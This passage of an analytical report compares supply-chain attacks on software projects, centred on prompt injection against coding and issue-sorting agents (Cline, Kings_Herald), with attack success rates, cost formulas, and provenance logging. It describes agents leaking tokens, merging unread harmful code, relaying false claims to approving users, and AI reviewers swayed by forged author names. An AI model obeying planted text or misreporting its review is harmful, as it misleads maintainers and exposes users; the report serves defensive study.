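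The inference is still strong. Someone planted instructions, and within days the nightly release began to fail as Khan's method would predict. About a week later a stranger claimed to have the credentials, and a week after that somebody used one of them. Neither Rizwan nor Khan proposes another way in. However, the person who opened the issue, the one who emailed Khan and the one who published the release could be different people. Wang and colleagues are probably right that the injection enabled the release, but they state this as fact when the published evidence only makes it likely.

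If they are right, the Cline attack began as a hijack and ended as an account compromise. The attacker depended on the agent until the token was stolen, so Cline could have stopped the attack before then by switching the agent off. Cline removed the agent on 9 February, but the unauthorised release still came eight days later because the attacker had a working credential by then, as the axios attackers did. Revoking the credential ended the attack.

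Cline told Khan on 10 February that its production releases needed a maintainer's approval, and that this had reduced its exposure. But the approval applied only to Cline's own release process, and anyone with an npm token can publish to npm without going through it. The axios attackers bypassed their target's usual release workflow in the same way.

### The cases side by side

| | XZ Utils | axios | Cline |
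|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of threat | Insider | Account compromise | Hijacked agent, then account compromise |
| Access needed at the start | None, since anyone could send patches | None, since anyone could contact the maintainer | A GitHub account, to open an issue |
| Time taken | About 28 months, from first patch to first bad release | About two weeks, from first contact to first bad release | 20 days, from the planted issue to the bad release |
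| Whose authority | Jia Tan's own, granted by Collin | Saayman's | Probably the issue-reading agent's, then whatever the npm token allowed |
| What the attacker changed | Test files in the repository and a build step in the release | One added dependency in the release | One added install instruction in the release |
| How people noticed | An engineer investigated slow logins | Outsiders detected the release within about 40 minutes | A monitoring company detected the release within 14 minutes |
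| What ended it | Distributions withdrew the bad versions and GitHub disabled the repository | npm removed the bad versions and revoked the tokens | Cline published a clean version and revoked the token |

The twenty days cover the whole gap between the planted issue and the release, and the thief may have had the token for most of that time. Nobody has explained the wait. We also cannot infer much from one case of each kind about how long such attacks usually take.

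The table shows that these incidents provide little evidence about code review. Jia Tan had permission to change the repository, but put the step that activated the backdoor where the repository's reviewers would never see it. The axios and Cline attackers altered only the published package. Rizwan reports that Cline reviewed every commit to its main branch between 21 December and 17 February and found none unauthorised, as expected, since the agent could not push code. In the login example, a reviewer can see the extra condition, but none of the three cases tested whether a reviewer would catch such a change.

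Speed of detection also depended on what the attackers changed. An added dependency or install instruction stands out when someone compares a release with the previous one, and monitoring companies do this automatically. The XZ backdoor lasted five weeks, hidden among files that a compression project might well contain. A harmful line that a coding agent writes during a real repair would be hidden more like the XZ backdoor, but the agent's owner would have the chance to read it before merging.

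### Asking the agent for a backdoor: Kings_Herald

Kings_Herald, the game bot whose player asked for a secret million points, is closer to the login example. Players use the bot on the chat service Discord, and it files each feature they ask for as a GitHub issue for the owner's coding agent to build. The issue with the hidden request, dated 10 September 2026, included instructions to keep the award quiet during review and a suggestion to disguise the player's name in the code if necessary.

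The attacker here needed even less than the one at Cline, because the whole attack fit in one message to a game bot. The attacker aimed to change the program itself using the authority of the owner's coding agent, without stealing credentials. Checking who opened the issue would not have helped much, because the project's own bot had filed it on the player's behalf.

Nakibly and Babo found the request still online two months later. They counted it as an attempt, which does not show that the agent complied. They also replayed the 43 attacks from issues and pull requests, including this one, against five current models, and none of the models carried out this request. That is only mildly reassuring, because each model gave a single response using simulated tools, whereas an agent building a feature works through many steps, and the owner's agent may run on a different model.

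So neither Kings_Herald nor Cline is a confirmed case of a hijacked agent writing a harmful change that a project then merged. The request in the Kings_Herald case had no known result. The result in the Cline case came through a stolen token, and the agent never touched the source code.

A successful attack of the Kings_Herald kind would also be harder to discover than either of the stolen-credential releases. Cline could compare each published version with its source code and its record of release runs, and version 2.3.0 matched neither. A secret award written by the owner's own agent would have arrived in the normal way, as part of a feature someone had genuinely requested. The owner would have had to find it by reading the code or the raw text of the issue.

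## What does each attack cost, and how far does it scale?

The player who asked Kings_Herald for a million points spent one chat message. The axios attackers spent about two weeks on one maintainer, and whoever was behind Jia Tan spent more than two years on one project. Despite that gap in effort, planted text isn't widespread, at least in the places where anyone has counted. Several published figures bear on why, though they measure quite different things.

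### What the attacker pays for each target

A GitHub account is free, and so is opening an issue. Sending the same text to a thousand projects takes little more effort than sending it to one. Most of the effort goes into preparation, because the attacker has to find projects whose agents read text from strangers and can do something the attacker wants.

That search takes little time or money for anyone with the right tool. Wang and colleagues wrote a scanner that looks for workflows in which an outsider's text can steer an AI step, and ran it over 13,392 workflows in about twelve minutes on one server. The scanner needs only the workflow files, which anyone can read in a public repository. *Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that also runs a private copy of each workflow, traces what reaches the model, and then searches for text that hijacks the agent.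 The tracing took an average of 481 seconds and $0.62 in model fees per workflow. The search for hijacking text took longer, but finished in less than an hour for nine in ten of the workflows that got that far. These figures exclude the skilled work of building the tool, which somebody has to do only once.

Stolen credentials are plentiful, and many come from infostealers, malware that copies saved passwords and login tokens from an infected computer. SpyCloud's *Top takeaways from the 2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* gives a median of seven credential leaks a year for small organisations and twenty for larger ones. An attacker with no particular target can use whatever has leaked, but one who wants the publishing token for a specific package may not find it and then has to deceive the token's owner, as the axios attackers did.

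SpyCloud, which sells monitoring for leaked credentials, also highlights that 73% of the ransomware victims Verizon examined had an infostealer infection or a credential leak in the year before the attack. We can't tell from this how much a leak raises the risk without the same figure for firms that weren't hit by ransomware. If most firms have several leaks a year, most victims will have had one too.

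According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), a news article on the same report, attackers now get their first access more often by exploiting software vulnerabilities than by using stolen credentials, for the first time in the report's 19 years. Descope, a company that sells login software, puts the share for credential abuse at 13%, down from 22% a year earlier. Part of the drop comes from a new category that includes some cases previously counted as credential abuse, and under last year's method the share would have been 16%. The data cover November 2024 to October 2025, so they largely predate the attacks on coding agents described here. The chart also leaves out breaches that Verizon classes as misuse, so it doesn't cover insiders.

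Recruiting a person takes the most resources, and the total is hard to state in money. A bribe has to outweigh the employee's salary, career and risk of prison, and the attacker must first find someone willing. Gaining a trusted position over time, as at XZ Utils, takes months or years of competent work. An attacker can also get someone hired under a false identity, and the United States has prosecuted people who helped North Koreans take remote technology jobs that way. The worker's salary may cover the expense of the placement, but at each target company someone has to pass the interviews and do the job well enough to keep it.

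### How often people try: the GitHub census

Nakibly and Babo confirmed the 43 attacks after searching 142.7 million GitHub items. These included every public issue and pull request opened from June to September 2026, about 95 million, and some 48 million older items and comments from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity. About 4.9 million of the items contained hidden text.

Most of the hidden text had nothing to do with agents. Two language models screened it and kept 13,141 items. In 7,890 of those, the text was guidance from the project's own issue or pull request templates, which GitHub had copied in automatically. The researchers read the remaining 5,251 and judged that 2,281 contained text meant for an AI system. Two thirds of that text was notes that projects had left for their own agents. The 2,281 items include the 43 attacks, or about one attack in every 3.3 million items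 searched.

The stronger of the two screening models labelled 1,019 of those 5,251 items as attacks, but hand review found that only 32 of them were. An automatic count alone would have overstated the number of attacks more than twentyfold.

Many of the 43 attackers had done some research on their targets. Twenty-four wrote for an agent that the project itself runs, usually one that sorts new issues. Nine named that agent's tools or output fields, which appear only in the project's workflow files. Nineteen chose repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic.

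There is no sign that attacks are becoming more frequent. The complete four-month crawl contains 15 attacks in June, 5 in July, 8 in August and 4 in September. June is high because all eleven bait issues were posted on a single day. Without them, the monthly counts are 4, 5, 8 and 4. Over the same months, the number of new issues and pull requests rose by 55%.

Several limits of the census lower its count. It leaves out visible text, so it would have missed the issue that someone planted at Cline in January. It also leaves out instructions planted in code, commit messages or agent configuration files. GH Archive held only about 2% of the issues that the full crawl recorded in August 2026, so the months before June are thinly covered.

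One rule may instead have made the count too high. Nakibly and Babo counted a probe as an attack if it sent data to an outside collection service, even one that security researchers favour. Six of the 43 did that, and some of those may have come from people hunting for bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay for reported weaknesses. Nakibly and Babo had little choice but to count them, since a project cannot tell a researcher's probe from a thief's.

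### Whether those attacks would have worked

Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks on five models, with each model acting as the kind of agent the attack targeted. They ran every item twice, once as posted and once with the hidden text removed. They counted a model as complying only if it did what the attacker wanted in the first run but not in the second.

GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five models, complied with 8 of the 43, one only in part. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 complied with none.

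Luna was most vulnerable to attacks that asked for a false verdict, following four of the eight, compared with four of the nineteen that tried to steal secrets. Seven of its eight failures occurred when it was acting as an issue-sorting agent. Nakibly and Babo point out that a small, fast model is the natural choice for a job that runs on every new issue. If so, the weakest of the five models is also the type most likely to read strangers' text.

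Zero successes in 43 attempts is still compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true success rate of up to about 7%, if every attack had the same independent chance of working. The tests also used single responses and simulated tools, which limits the results, as it did for the Kings_Herald request. The models' instructions approximated those of real projects, which may have better or worse defences.

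Some of the resistance left the task undone. Opus 5.5 returned no answer to 22 of the 43 items and Sonnet 5.5 to 16, compared with six and four when the hidden text was removed. An agent that returns no answer has not been hijacked, but it hasn't sorted the issue either, so an attacker who only wanted to stop it working would have succeeded.

### Attacks that the researchers refined first

Most attackers in the census seem to have written one version and posted it. *Trojan Horse* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who keep revising. Its system, TrojanForge, takes a healthy repository and an ordinary development task and plants malicious code intended to run while the agent does the task. It tests the result on the target agent and, if the attack fails, revises it and tries again, for up to three rounds of four versions each. An attack succeeds if the harm actually occurs in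 the test copy and the agent doesn't notice.

TrojanForge succeeded in 384 of 536 cases, or 72%. The results depended on the attacker's goal:

| Goal of the planted code | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Add a hidden way in | 130 of 136 | 96% |
| Change security settings | 108 of 136 | 79% |
| Send out secrets | 74 of 132 | 56% |
| Delete important files | 72 of 132 | 55% |

The backdoor attack is the closest to the login example because the planted code changed things like the repository's login code or its list of accounts. All four agents tested did badly against it. Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, had the best overall record, but TrojanForge still succeeded against it 65% of the time.

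The attacker in this study starts from a much stronger position than a stranger who files an issue, because they control files in the repository, as the author of a project that a developer downloads would. As with the poisoned tests described earlier, the agent runs the project's code without noticing what that code does. The 72% therefore measures how often the agent fails to notice, rather than the chance that it follows a planted instruction.

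The study does show well that trying again helps. Yang and colleagues compared the full system on DeepSeek's agent with a crude version that made one attempt at a random spot. The crude version sent out secrets in 2.9% of cases and deleted files in none. Against the same agent and model, the full system sent out secrets in 76% of cases and deleted files in 44%.

They also argue that the attacks get cheaper as the system remembers what worked on earlier repositories, but the evidence for this is weaker. For backdoors, the system succeeded in 30 of 34 repositories without memory and 32 with it.

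Fendley and colleagues found that persistence also helps attacks that do rely on planted instructions. They tested nine pairings of a model with a workflow component, and their tool got past every defence in all nine, after an average of two to six attempts. Of two general methods for making models break their rules, one succeeded in only two of the nine and the other in three. The tool benefited from knowledge of the particular workflow. When it wasn't given the conditions that start the agent, it failed in eight of the nine. The models tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are older than those in the census replay. Willison reported that a hired firm made 720 attempts against Anthropic's newest models and all failed, so results from older models may overstate the present danger.

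### How many workflows are open to attack

An attack also needs an exploitable workflow. Wang and colleagues scanned 13,392 workflows with an AI component and found 881 with a path by which an outsider's text could influence the AI step or something after it. In 362 of these, a check blocked the path, usually by limiting who can start the agent. The researchers reviewed the rest by hand and judged 496 exploitable, 3.7% of those scanned.

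Fendley and colleagues examined 112,568 workflows from active repositories and reported that an outsider could hijack 4,174 of them, which is, by coincidence, also 3.7%. Wang and colleagues confirmed their cases by reading them, whereas Fendley and colleagues attacked private copies with fake secrets and also counted cases in which a maintainer starts the agent without noticing what an outsider has planted. Neither team attacked a live project. *GitInject* (2026) reproduces eleven attacks on workflows that really run, using agents from four AI providers. This is good evidence that such attacks can work outside a simulation.

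In most of the cases Wang and colleagues confirmed, an outsider's text influences a model's answer, and an ordinary script then acts on that answer, for example by applying a label or running a command. The outsider only needs the model to write the wrong words where a script will use them without checking.

### Why the published rates differ so much

| Figure | What it measures | What the attacker can do |
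|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3.3 million (Nakibly and Babo) | Hidden attacks per GitHub item, whether or not they worked | Post an issue or pull request |
| 3.7% (Wang and colleagues; Fendley and colleagues) | Workflows that an outsider could exploit | Post text that an AI step reads |
| 0% to 19% (Nakibly and Babo) | Real attacks that a model obeyed, with one response each | Post an issue or pull request, once |
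| 72% (Yang and colleagues) | Cases that ended in unnoticed harm | Control repository files and revise up to twelve times |

The one in 3.3 million figure describes how people behave, not how often attacks succeed, and most of the items in its denominator belong to projects that may have no agent to attack. The 3.7% figure describes how projects set up their workflows. The other two figures are success rates, but for attackers who differ in access and patience.

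Both of those studies tested GPT-5.6 Luna. The census attacks worked on it 19% of the time, while TrojanForge succeeded in 73% of cases when the model ran inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. None of the census attacks worked on GPT-5.6 Terra, but when Yang and colleagues gave it the 384 repositories that TrojanForge had already poisoned successfully, the planted code worked in 64% of them. The gap must come partly from the different access and partly from the revising. The DeepSeek comparison suggests that the revising matters a lot, because the access stayed the same there and only the attacker's method changed.

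### A formula for expected successes

The pieces fit into one calculation. For an attacker who sends text to a number of projects, hoping that an agent will write a harmful change,

$$E = N \times r \times c \times s$$

where $E$ is the expected number of successes, $N$ the number of targets, $r$ the share whose agent reads the text, $c$ the share of those agents that comply, and $s$ the share of the resulting changes that survive review. Each rate applies only to the cases that got through the step before it.

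The numbers below are invented to show how the formula behaves. The 4% is close to the share of workflows that Wang and colleagues found open to outsiders. The 1% and 20% for compliance are guesses informed by published results, which range from zero to very high. The 10% for review is a pure guess, since none of the known cases tested review.

| | Many targets, harmful change | Many targets, leaked key | Chosen targets, harmful change |
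|---|---|---|---|
| Targets ($N$) | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50 |
| Agent reads the text ($r$) | 4% | 4% | 90% |
| Agent complies ($c$) | 1% | 1% | 20% |
| Change survives review ($s$) | 10% | 100% (no review) | 10% |
| Expected successes ($E$) | 0.4 | 4 | 0.9 |

An attacker who picks fifty projects carefully does better here than one who posts to ten thousand at random, which fits the advance research that Nakibly and Babo found. Trying to steal a key instead of changing code multiplies the yield by ten, because nobody reviews a leak before it happens. This may partly explain why theft was the most common goal in the census. However, the attacker still has to use the key before somebody revokes it.

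Adding the attacker's spending shows which attacks get cheaper with scale. Let $F$ be the one-off cost of preparation and $k$ the cost of each further target. The cost per success is then

$$\frac{F + kN}{N \times r \times c \times s} = \frac{F}{N \times r \times c \times s} + \frac{k}{r \times c \times s}$$

As $N$ grows, the first term on the right approaches zero and the second stays constant. For planted text, $k$ is almost zero, so each extra target lowers the cost per success. If the attacker studies each project first, $k$ rises to perhaps an hour of machine time and some model fees, which is still very little.

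For an insider, $k$ is nearly the whole cost. A willing person doesn't need to be persuaded by hidden text, so $r$ and $c$ are both close to 1, and someone who knows the reviewers' habits may have a better $s$ than any agent. But attacking another company takes another insider and months more work. Stolen credentials fall between insiders and hijacked agents. Credentials that have already leaked cost little each, but deceiving another maintainer, as the axios attackers did, would take much of the same effort again.

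The formula counts only the first victims. All three kinds of attack can spread further if the first victim publishes software that others install. The axios attackers had a single target, but so many people install axios that the attack spread widely despite a high $k$. When one project is that widely installed, an attacker may be quite willing to spend what it takes to target a person.

### When many projects run the same model

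$E$ is an average, and the same average can describe very different risks. In the first column, the agents of 400 projects read the text and each has a 1% chance of complying, so an average of four are hijacked. If the 400 outcomes are independent, the number hijacked will nearly always be between zero and nine.

Now suppose all 400 run the same model in the same way, and a given text either works on that model or doesn't. The average would still be four hijacks per text, but one text in a hundred would hijack all 400 and the rest none.

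Real cases lie somewhere between these extremes. If $n$ projects read the text and $\rho$ is the correlation between any two of their outcomes, the standard deviation of the number hijacked is

$$\sqrt{n \, c \, (1-c) \, [1 + (n-1)\rho]}$$

With $n = 400$ and $c = 1\%$, this is about 2 when $\rho$ is 0, 13 when $\rho$ is 0.1, and 40 when $\rho$ is 1, so even a modest correlation makes a very bad day much more likely.

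Anyone can pay to use the same model, so an attacker can also try one text after another on a private copy of a workflow and post only the one that works. The compliance rate for that text is then whatever the attacker measured, rather than 1%, and the targets see none of the failed attempts. Someone who bribes employees can't do this, because there is no copy of an employee to test on.

Yang and colleagues provide the best evidence that projects share weaknesses because they share a model. They replayed their poisoned repositories while swapping either the model or the program that runs it and carries out its commands. Changing the model within one program moved the attack success rate by 22 to 31 percentage points, while changing the program around one model moved it by at most 9. With Opus 4.8, the rate stayed between 27.6% and 29.4% in all four programs. Two teams that use the same model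 in different tools are therefore likely to be vulnerable to many of the same attacks.

Some attacks also work across different models. A repository poisoned to deceive one agent still worked on others in 59% of cases when the goal was to leak secrets, and in 36% when it was to add a backdoor. These figures include only attacks that had already succeeded once, so they measure how well successful attacks transfer, not how often attacks succeed in the first place.

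Workflows that share a component also tend to be exposed to the same attacks. Of the 496 exploitable workflows that Wang and colleagues confirmed, 79% use GitHub's ai-inference action, which lets a workflow query a language model. An attacker who learns one unsafe way of using the action can look for hundreds of workflows that use it that way.

Real projects differ more than they would in the worst case, because they give their agents different instructions, tools and permissions. Fendley and colleagues' tool did much worse without knowledge of the particular workflow. A model can also respond differently to the same text each time. Correlation helps defenders too, because one change by a provider can protect every customer at once. In the census replay, removing hidden comments before they reached the model reduced compliance to zero, so a provider that did this would protect all its customers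 from at least this type of attack.

Human insiders do not fail together in this way. Bribing one developer does not help persuade the next, and every approach adds another person who might report it. Even when insiders are connected, as when one government places many workers, each has to be recruited, hired and kept in place separately. But training cannot correct all developers overnight, the way a model update can sometimes fix every agent.

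Agents sometimes report injection attempts. In the census replay, Sonnet 5.5 did so in 24 of its 43 runs and Haiku 5.5 in 12, while Opus 5.5 never did. These reports could make mass posting riskier for the attacker if somebody reads them.

### Why attempts are rare although each is cheap

Part of the answer is that the census covers only hidden text, so it misses some attempts. But this can't be the whole explanation unless visible attacks vastly outnumber hidden ones. Excluding the account that posted bait in its own eleven repositories, the census found attacks on 21 repositories. Fendley and colleagues counted 4,174 hijackable workflows. That is about 200 hijackable workflows for every repository where the census found an attack, though the two figures don't describe the same set of projects.

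A post is free, but one written without study or testing seems to have a poor chance of working, and perhaps almost none against the newest models. An attacker who understands this can either do the study and testing or use another method, such as exploiting vulnerabilities, now the most common way in, or using the credentials that organisations leak several times a year. A criminal who already makes money from those methods has little reason to learn a new one with uncertain returns.

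What an attacker stands to gain also varies greatly. Many open workflows belong to tiny projects, and their agents may be able to do little more than apply a label. The text planted at Cline was valuable to the attacker because it could lead to a publishing token for a popular package. If only a small fraction of the open workflows lead to access that valuable, far fewer than 4,174 are worth attacking.

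Fear of exposure might be another reason, since a public issue leaves the method visible to everyone. The evidence for this is mixed. Most of the 43 attacks were still online in November, and the attackers generally did not use throwaway accounts, which suggests they did not expect trouble.

None of these reasons is a lasting barrier. Yang and colleagues held back the part of TrojanForge that generates attacks, but a criminal group could build something similar, and each user after the first would pay very little. The count is so small that one person can change it, as the account behind the bait issues did in a day.

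## What do the records show about who made the change?

Suppose a developer at the company notices the extra condition in the login check some weeks after it went live and looks up who added it. Git keeps the history of every line, GitHub records which accounts pushed and approved the change, and a coding agent may have left a log of its work. If the agent was hijacked, all of these records can be accurate and still leave out the outsider who asked for the condition.

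### Six records of one change

A Git commit names an author, who wrote the change, and a committer, who added it to the history. Git copies both names from the settings on the computer where someone makes the commit, and that person can type any name there. The co-author line that people and tools add to a commit message is also unreliable. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), which looks for signs of AI agents in fixes for published security flaws, warns that anyone can write such a line and that a name resembling a tool's can belong to a human.

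A commit signature is much harder to fake. The signer's software computes it from the whole commit with a private key, and GitHub marks the commit as Verified if the signature matches a key it knows. A match shows that whoever controlled the key signed exactly this commit. Ravich and Fire (2026), in *Stylometric Defenses Against Author Impersonation in Software Repositories*, point out that signatures and access controls identify who authorised a change, not necessarily who wrote it. They also cite a study of about 50,000 critical open-source projects in which only 2% of users signed all their commits, so a missing signature is seldom suspicious.

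GitHub also knows which account pushed the commit, because pushing requires a login or a token. It records who approved the pull request, and if an agent did the work there may be a session log of its steps. For the login check, assuming that nobody has forged the free-text fields, the six records would look like this:

| Record | Insider | Account compromise | Hijacked agent | Includes the planted text? |
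|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author and committer | The developer, correctly | The developer, wrongly | The agent, correctly | No |
| Signature | Valid, if the developer signs | Usually missing, unless the thief also has the signing key | Valid, if the agent signs | No |
| Account that pushed | The developer's | The developer's, in the thief's hands | The agent's | No |
| Token | The developer's own | The stolen one | The one issued for the agent's run | No |
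| Reviewer | Whoever approved it | Whoever approved it | Whoever approved it | No |
| Session log | None, unless the developer used an agent | None, unless the thief used an agent | The agent's steps and some of what it read | Perhaps in part |

When an insider makes the change, the record names the right person but doesn't show intent, and a guilty developer can always claim that someone stole the account. Andres Freund had to consider that possibility for Jia Tan. Weeks of mailing-list discussion, which is not part of any commit, persuaded him otherwise.

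When an account is compromised, the same fields identify the victim. Clues to the theft have to come from elsewhere, such as a login from an unfamiliar place or a developer who remembers being asleep when the change was made.

In the hijack, every entry is correct, because the agent did write the condition with its own token and somebody did approve it. Commits by GitHub's cloud agent list Copilot as author and the person who set the task as co-author, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026). In the example, that person is the maintainer who assigned the issue, and the outsider's name appears nowhere in the commit.

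An agent that runs on a developer's own computer can leave a more misleading record, because it often uses that developer's Git settings and credentials. If it adds no label of its own, its commit looks the same as an insider's, and it is hard to check whether a developer who says "my agent did that" is telling the truth.

### Does the change look like its author's work?

One way to check the name on a commit is to compare the commit with that person's earlier work. Ravich and Fire trained a model on 398,505 Linux kernel commits, made by 4,474 developers over about 21 years, to judge whether two commits came from the same person. On developers it had not seen in training, it scored 0.93, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The commit messages contributed more to this score than the code did.

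The researchers then tested the model, without retraining it, on two past attacks. In 2021, someone slipped a backdoor into PHP's source code in two commits that carried maintainers' names. The model ranked both within about the most suspicious 1% of the commits it checked. In a 2026 campaign called ForceMemo, attackers added malicious commits under the names of developers whose accounts they had taken over. The model could score 28 of these commits, and it typically ranked only one legitimate commit in the same repository as more suspicious. These results are encouraging for detecting account compromise, but both tests were retrospective, and 1% of a busy project's commits is still a lot to review.

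The method would not help with a hijacked agent, because the agent wrote the login condition itself, probably in the same style as the repair around it. Agents may also make the method less reliable for stolen accounts. Once developers start handing work to an agent, their commits will stop resembling their earlier ones, even though nobody has stolen their accounts.

### A log of everything the agent read

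Only the session log might contain the outsider's words, and GitHub has made its version more useful during 2026. *Introducing the Agents tab in your repository* (GitHub, 2026) describes logs that list the agent's tool calls with short previews of the results. Since March, each of the cloud agent's commits has included a permanent link to the log, so a reviewer or auditor can find out why the agent made a change. *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (GitHub, 2026) explains that the agent has also signed its commits since April. The signature covers the commit message, so nobody can replace the link without invalidating the signature.

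Someone investigating the login check could follow that link and find that the agent had read the outsider's issue. But a preview might not show the request for the extra condition, which came below a plausible bug report. The request might also be missing from the issue itself, since the issue's author can edit it after the agent has read it.

To fill the gap, the log would need the exact text of each item as the agent received it, including the parts that GitHub's pages do not display. It would also need the item's address, the time, and the account that GitHub's data lists as the author. Separate software should write the log, because an agent that can run commands may be able to alter files on its own machine.

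The log then needs a link to the commit that would reveal any later change to the log. The software can provide one by putting a hash of the log in the commit message before signing. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the input changes. An investigator who later receives a copy of the log can hash it and check that the result matches the one in the commit message. A web address alone doesn't give this protection, since whoever runs the server could change what it returns.

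Even a complete log lists only what the agent read, which may be forty files and three issues, and doesn't show which item caused the condition. An investigator could run the task again with one item removed, much as Nakibly and Babo replayed the census attacks with and without the hidden text. One replay would not be enough, because a model can respond differently each time. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026) reports this kind of variation in a related task, in which Claude Code reviewed 16 pull requests ten more times each after rejecting them. It rejected 14 of them every time, but 7 of the 160 reviews ended in acceptance. If the extra condition appeared in nine of ten replays with one of the issues and in none of ten without it, the cause would be fairly clear. The company can run this test only while the provider still offers the same model.

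Storing everything the agents read would be cheap. If an agent reads a million tokens in a long run, at about four bytes each, and the company has a thousand such runs a day, that comes to 4 GB a day, or about 1.5 TB a year.

The log's contents are the bigger problem, because a record of everything the agent read may include private code, customers' details from bug reports and any passwords the agent came across. Stealing the agent's secrets was the most common goal in the census, and attackers could also steal them from the log. The company could redact sensitive passages, but that might remove the planted text too. It could instead store only a hash of each item, which reveals almost nothing by itself. If a copy of the issue survives elsewhere, the hash can confirm that it matches what the agent read.

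### Evidence the victim does not control

At Cline, a copy of the records did survive elsewhere. The account that planted the instructions copied Cline's repository at 03:39 UTC on 28 January 2026, and twelve minutes later it opened the issue with the instructions in the title. Within about another five minutes it had closed the issue and changed the title to "user error". Over the next three days it opened and closed more test issues. The original issue has since disappeared from Cline's repository, and the account from GitHub.

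Michael Bargury found the original title in GH Archive, the public record that the census also searched. Neither Cline nor the attacker could edit that copy. His *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* uses the same archive to trace the account's other activity. The day before, the account had tried a different attack on a test repository belonging to New Relic, a software company. Bargury also concludes that the attacker took the idea from Adnan Khan, whose test copy of Cline's repository had been public since early January with his trial instructions visible.

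Khan had used several accounts for his tests, and the archive alone was not enough to distinguish them from the attacker's without a statement from him. Bargury also writes that he could not recover the attacker's scripts, although his own list of evidence marks one as recovered.

He attributes both the planted issue and the unauthorised npm release to the same unknown actor, with "high confidence". The archived events support this well for the issue, but they do not cover npm, so the link to the release is an inference. He is also confident that the account belonged to a bug bounty hunter, because it attacked New Relic's test repository, used a data-collection service popular with security testers and published what he considers a harmless release. That is plausible, but thieves can use the same service, and a harmless release does not rule out other uses of the token.

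Bargury did much of this work with AI agents and published the sessions. *Claude Code transcript* (2026) shows him giving the advisory to one agent and telling it to direct a team of specialist agents through the investigation. This saves a great deal of time, but it is risky in this kind of case because the investigating agents have to read evidence that includes text written to hijack an AI agent.

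Other victims may not find the planted text in the archive. Nakibly and Babo put its coverage at 2% for August 2026, so an issue planted that month would have about a one in fifty chance of being there if coverage was roughly random. Since 9 October 2025 the archive has also lacked the descriptions of pull requests, so it would have no copy of text planted in one. A company that wants dependable evidence can have GitHub send a copy of each new issue and each edit to the company's own server.

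The attack text often stays online. When Nakibly and Babo fetched their 43 attacks again on 10 November 2026, 34 were still up with the hidden text intact, one had changed and eight were gone. Seven of those eight were bait issues that their own author had removed. Microsoft's Wassette repository had removed the eighth, the only attack taken down by a targeted project. Some projects had closed the issue, but an agent that opens a closed issue can still read the text. Deleting the issue keeps later agents from reading it, but it is worth saving a copy first, because the issue may be the only record of what the attacker wrote.

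The accounts behind the attacks were mostly well established. Among the 35 attacks whose author still has an account, the median account was 2.8 years old when the attack was posted, and only two were less than a month old. A rule against brand-new accounts would have stopped few of these attacks. These figures leave out accounts that no longer exist, such as the one used at Cline, so throwaway accounts may be more common among all the attacks than among these 35.

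Thirteen of the 43 attacks came from the repository owner's own account, and eleven of those were the bait issues. Another 29 came from accounts with no connection to the project, and one came from an account that no longer exists. An old account gives investigators a history to examine, but the name on the planted text may belong to another victim whose account the attacker stole.

### When the agent is wrong about who wrote something

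A coding agent told to follow only a maintainer's advice also has to work out which comments a maintainer wrote. As described earlier, researchers got Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI to mistake an outsider's comment for a maintainer's. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* also tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on data such as GitHub comments, emails and calendar entries, in which part of an outsider's text imitated the trusted details around it. When the data was in the format that GitHub's tools commonly return, each model gave the attacker's false details as its answer in 31% to 43% of the attack tests. All six models are older than those in the census replay.

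In simulated office tasks such as email and banking, an agent running GPT-5.2 followed planted instructions in 0.2% of 935 attacks. But false details about the data, such as its source, misled the agent in 49.1% of 108 attacks.

A user who reviews the command may not catch this. All three coding agents ask for approval before they run a command, but the explanation they showed the user repeated the false claim that the maintainer had recommended it. If the user trusted that explanation and approved the command, the record would accurately show that a person had approved it, but not that the approval was based on a false statement.

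In another attack on the same three agents, an outsider submitted a pull request containing harmful code, with a description that led the agent to treat the code as something it had already reviewed and found harmless. The agent merged the change without reading it. If the team kept only the agent's summary, its records would show a review that never happened, whereas a log of the tool calls would show that the agent never fetched the code.

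The available detectors did little. One that looks for planted instructions caught none of the 108 attacks. Another, which compares the agent's actions with the user's request, referred 14 of the attacks to a human but gave the correct reason for only one. Adding an unpredictable code to the names of the genuine data fields worked better. It reduced the attacks' success rate to 3% or less in the simpler tests on this format, and to 28.7% in the office tasks.

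Some projects let their own agents leave each other notes in hidden comments, which creates an opening for impersonation because anyone who can comment could type the same words. Nakibly and Babo found 47 such notes, in ten projects, that record an approval, a change that is ready to merge or a skipped check. They did not examine whether the programs that read these notes verify who wrote them, and they saw no attack that copied a genuine note.

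### AI reviewers and borrowed names

The reviewer in the table may also be an AI system, in which case the free-text author field can affect the approval. SC Media reports that in a 2026 test, the security firm Manifold forged the author's name and email on a commit and got an AI reviewer to approve it. The workflow had a rule to automatically approve requests from "recognized industry legends", so the result reflects the rule at least as much as the model. But the rule relied on the author field, where anyone can enter any name.

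Without such a rule, the effect of a name varies between models. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to find security flaws in identical code, and changed only what they told the models about its author. Mistral Small 3's detection rate was 17.5 percentage points lower when it was told that a principal security engineer had written the code than when the prompt did not mention an author. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught almost the same number of flaws whether it was told the author was that engineer or a junior developer, but it caught 12 only under the junior's name and 15 only under the engineer's. GPT-5.2 caught slightly more under the engineer's name.

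When a model flagged more flaws under a particular name, its false alarms generally rose by almost the same amount. The name therefore changed how readily the model called code unsafe, but barely improved its ability to tell safe code from unsafe code.

Shahriar and colleagues then built a simulated review tool and attacked it with a forged author, a reassuring description and invented results from earlier checks. At its most effective, the attack hid 97% of the flaws that the tool had caught before. Telling the model to ignore the surrounding information did not fix the problem. Because the attack combined several forgeries, we can't attribute the 97% to the forged name alone. The attack also assumes someone who can already commit to the repository, so the result applies better to insiders and credential thieves than to a stranger who files an issue.

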